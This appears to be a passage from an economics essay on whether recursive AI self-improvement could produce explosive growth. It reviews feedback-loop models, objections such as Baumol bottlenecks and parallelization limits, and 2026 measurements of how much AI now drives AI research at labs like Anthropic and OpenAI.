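An economy contains many such loops, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how to add them up. The strength of each loop is the product of its links, where a link is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by one per cent. For AI software, suppose that algorithms 1 per cent more efficient make AI systems a per cent more capable, and that systems 1 per cent more capable speed up the search for better algorithms by b per cent. Progress then accelerates without more people or chips if

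a × b > β

If β for software were 1.5 and a were 0.5, b would have to be above 3.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, apply this kind of reasoning to several branches of research that help one another. They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating only 5 per cent of research elsewhere leads to infinite output within six years. This result describes the model, not a real economy, but it shows that a little automation across many fields can have a large effect, because growth need not depend on software alone.

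### Land then, labour now

The Industrial Revolution suggests a second version of the argument, in which growth takes off when people find a substitute for whatever is scarce. In Britain coal took the place of land as the main source of energy, and land's share of production fell by almost half. Labour is the scarce input now, and AI might replace it as coal replaced land.

If so, the effect could be larger. Coal removed one limit, but the new mills still needed workers, and the British population never grew much faster than 1.4 per cent a year. Machines that replaced labour would leave natural resources as the main fixed input, with a share about a tenth of land's share in England before 1760.

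The comparison's weak point is that labour's share of income has hardly fallen in the 2020s. Labour also has far more uses than farmland ever had, from nursing to mending roofs. AI could become a huge industry and still depend on people who build power stations, run chip factories or work in the trades that buy its services. To test the comparison, economists would need to know how much of the economy AI accounts for and how much labour its whole supply chain needs. They follow the first closely but have hardly measured the second.

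Coal, the substitute in Britain's case, supplied half of England's energy by 1700, but output per person did not grow at a modern rate until after 1830. If AI followed the same course, labour's share of income would start to fall well before the economy took off, and it would be reasonable to conclude that no takeoff is close. But Britain's delay came partly from the time it took to dig mines and build engines, and software may spread faster.

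Trammell and Korinek's review also has a counterpart to Hansen and Prescott's model, in which factories open once they become profitable at the going wage. In their version, owners start building robot workers once capital per worker passes a threshold, because wages are then high enough to make the robots worth their cost. On Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the United States ($70 trillion of capital, 165 million workers and a labour share of 0.7), capital per worker is about $424,000, and a machine that did everything an average worker does would pay for itself at any price below roughly $1 million if it lasted as long as other equipment. Price is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for long once such a machine exists. Trammell and Korinek conclude more generally that if people can build machines for all work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building, even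 if AI improves slowly.

### Tasks that machines cannot do

Most economists who doubt explosive growth point to the tasks that would remain after automation. When machines make some things cheap, people spend more of their income on things that are still hard to produce, and workers move there. Televisions have become cheaper while health care and child care have become more expensive. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. Growth then depends on the essential things that are hardest to improve, so an economy can automate nearly every task while its growth rate stays the same.

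If output needs many equally large tasks in fixed proportions, and machines do 90 per cent of them at no cost, workers can concentrate on the remaining tenth and produce ten times as much. Growth from automation then stops until machines take over more tasks. If they later do 99 per cent, output is a hundred times its original level.

Growth depends on how fast machines take over the last tasks. Raising the share of tasks automated from 90 to 99 per cent in eight years would increase output by 33 per cent a year, while doing so over a century would increase it by 2.3 per cent a year. This is why Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances quickly enough.

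The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it does, how well it does them and how much the remaining tasks limit progress. A field where researchers have to wait for cells to grow would gain much less than one where nearly all the work takes place on a computer.

The Baumol effect is a good reason to expect a long period in which AI is impressive but growth is ordinary. But it cannot show that some tasks will always need people. The tasks most likely to always need them may be those where customers want a person, such as sport, religious services and some kinds of care.

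### Diminishing returns to ideas and researchers

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a Foundation for American Innovation essay replying to Erdil and Besiroglu, mainly objects that the models' results are very sensitive to the returns they assume. If doubling machines exactly doubles output, growth continues forever, but if it yields slightly less, growth fades. The models therefore get explosive growth by assuming returns that economists rarely observe.

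This describes the first equation in this section fairly well, but it fits the version with research less well. In that version, growth accelerates whenever γ is above 0.68, even if returns to machines diminish strongly. The essay responds that λ/β would not stay at 0.32 but would drift towards zero, because with an unlimited supply of AI researchers each extra one would add less, as each extra guest worker does in Qatar.

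The essay gives no evidence for this drift, but *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) develops a better version of the same worry. Two identical factories produce twice as much as one, but two research teams that write the same paper have produced only one paper. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work and combine the results. Trammell's example is a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements one round after another.

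He calls the means of dividing up research "parallelization technology", and expects this to improve too. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents is an early example. The outcome depends on how fast it improves:

| How fast the ability to divide research improves | Result of automating research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the research effort grows | An explosion, as in the standard models |
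| Faster than technology itself, but slower than research effort | An explosion, but a slower one |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary growth | Possibly a higher growth rate, without endless acceleration |

AIs doing research can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and records, so Trammell expects a large one-off gain when they replace people. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

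It is hard to choose between the three cases from historical evidence. Human research effort has grown by less than 5 per cent a year, so nobody has seen what happens when the number of researchers multiplies within months. Estimates such as 0.32 come from periods of slow growth and may not apply to such an increase. Trammell proposes giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents and measuring how quickly progress stops improving as the groups grow. He thinks automated research would probably cause a technological explosion, but that the historical figures are not enough to show that it would happen or when.

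The Foundation for American Innovation essay ends with a more moderate forecast. It cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that productivity grows by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. In his account, that amount has risen only three times, in Britain between 1650 and 1700 and around 1830, and in the United States around 1930. A new general technology such as AI would raise it again, and the growth rate would jump and gradually fall back. This fits the British record reasonably well. But machines that replaced researchers would differ from electricity in exactly the respect that matters in the models, so the three earlier rises are weak evidence for the size of the next.

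### Factories and customers

Even if AI could do all the thinking, people or machines would still have to build things. In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they describe as a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect physical production to speed up later and more slowly than AI research. Programmers can copy a trained model millions of times at once, but making a million copies of the first good humanoid robot would take years. Robots also improve more slowly. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

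They expect the first gains to come from AI directing human workers. AI systems could watch manual workers through phone cameras, advise them and plan their work. If average workers came close to the best, average firms came close to the best firms, and office workers moved to manual jobs, physical output might rise about tenfold. That figure is the product of three guesses (2 × 3 × 2, rounded down), each of which assumes that most people would accept such direction.

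Robots would drive further growth as that gain ran out. The world's stock of industrial robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that robots able to build more robots could double in about a year at first. Growth would then speed up, because people and machines learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar think the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

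If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year, the first three take three years, the next three take eighteen months and the next three take nine. An unlimited number of doublings would fit into six years, so physical limits would end the process before then. If the rate doubled after every doubling, the total would be two years, and if it doubled after every five, the total would be ten. If the first doubling took six years, as the last one did, the six-year total would become 36.

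The need for factories is a strong argument against growth exploding within months of human-level AI, but a weaker one against it exploding at all. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that a lack of raw materials would prevent an explosion, because people have always found substitutes before a shortage capped growth. But the economy was growing by a few per cent a year, so people had decades to find each substitute.

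The other physical objection in the Foundation for American Innovation essay is that growth could run out of buyers. A pizzeria can become more efficient as it grows, but eventually its customers want hamburgers. Rich people have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they own. The essay argues that if machine owners spent all their income on more machines, they would soon have factories without customers.

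This objection applies to consumption more than to output, because world output includes new machines and people can keep ordering those for a long time. In one case that Trammell and Korinek review, robots build robots without human help, but consumer goods still require human labour. If capital's share in consumer goods is a third and the number of robots grows by 30 per cent a year, consumption grows by only 10 per cent. Living standards would still double every seven years, far faster than during the Industrial Revolution.

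### AI research on the five tests

AI research is the first place where such a loop could appear, and companies already use AI to make AI. People disagree about whether to call this "recursive self-improvement". METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to accelerate growth, or for AI that improves itself without people. Hanson and Yudkowsky had nearly the same argument in 2008. The five tests avoid this dispute by treating each feature separately, and the table lists the measurements relevant to them.

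| Measurement | Result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that its model Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, with Claude rating the work |
| Daily spending on coding agents by the median OpenAI researcher | Near zero in February 2026, about $600 in late August | OpenAI |
| Productivity of Anthropic staff using its best internal model | About 12 times as high | Staff's own estimates, in polls and interviews |
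| Rise in AI research productivity per point on a capability index | About 9%, with 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration | Cunningham and colleagues, from reported gains |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier pace | METR, with Anthropic's data and index |

The first test, whether output feeds back, is the easiest to pass. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's figure in September, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic got it. The company drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the automation from zero to five. "Leads" means level four, where AI does most of the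 task from a general instruction and people only supervise. Anthropic is not an ideal source, because it used its own product to grade that product, and staff may keep fuller records of tasks they give to AI. But small errors in the ratings cannot explain the rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months.

OpenAI's spending figures show the same trend, with a steep rise from late July. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guesses that the rise came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending on agents measures how much researchers use them, not how much the agents help.

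On the second test, AI research differs from every feedback loop in British industry. A better model does part of the thinking that goes into its successor, so the thinking capacity in the loop improves with each round, whereas a better lathe did not make the mechanic smarter. The improvement is only partial, because the people who choose the questions and judge the answers are no smarter than before.

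AI research fails the third test for that reason. None of the work that Anthropic measured in August was fully autonomous. The loop also depends on outside chips, electricity and data. Cunningham and colleagues note that progress in algorithms has historically depended on ever more computing power, and that shortages of electricity or capital could slow growth in computing power.

The fourth test, whether k is above one, would decide whether the loop takes off. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Since coding agents arrived, the gain has been about 9 per cent per point, and they see signs that this gain is rising. The 9 per cent estimate rests on engineers' reported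 gains, and two of the team call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and lasting acceleration.

Those reported gains may overstate how much AI can contribute to research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The agents do contribute to advanced research, but so far they have mostly picked the low-hanging fruit, and their early success is weak evidence of how they will do on harder problems. METR tested AI agents on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and that each further 1 per cent took about 16 hours of skilled work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models the already optimised program and up to $10,000 of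 computing, and found that AI agents had so far made only small contributions to the contest.

The most thorough measurement, an eleven-week study that METR published on 5 November 2026, is newer and more favourable to AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the study found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not cause this. It found no sign of a serious bottleneck, and expected fully autonomous work, still a small part of the total, to become more important soon.

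Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, an Argentine report, adds that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, and lists several caveats. To protect trade secrets, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. METR's wider range for the speed-up is a factor of 1.3 to 3. This study is also not independent of the one by Cunningham and colleagues, because Cunningham works at METR and two of the datasets come from the same few companies.

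Staff estimated a twelvefold gain in their own work, but the models improved less than twice as fast. Part of the difference is timing, because the twelvefold figure describes October alone and the figure for the models covers a year. People also tend to overrate how much a tool helps them. The rest is expected from the Baumol effect and Trammell's argument, since a researcher who writes code twelve times as fast still has to wait for experiments.

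A doubling of pace does not show that k is above one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number for AI research that works like k, and points out that progress can be fast without feeding on itself, for example because of more spending. A loop can also pass the threshold before anyone sees an acceleration. A one-off gain from better tools would raise the pace and leave it there, while a k above one would keep raising it. One year of data is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the 1.9 figure could be the start of either.

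Even a k above one might not restart economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making a training program run faster, from the broad ones that most jobs require. AI's narrow capabilities could improve explosively while its broad ones improve only gradually.

The last test is the length of a cycle, which is far shorter for AI than for any historical loop. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, a month or two apart. Each one probably had little influence on the next, because work on successive models overlaps, so a full cycle in which one model helps to design another takes longer than a month or two. Even a year-long cycle would be at least twenty times as fast as the cycle of British craft skill, in which each new mechanic had to grow up and learn the trade before he could train the next.
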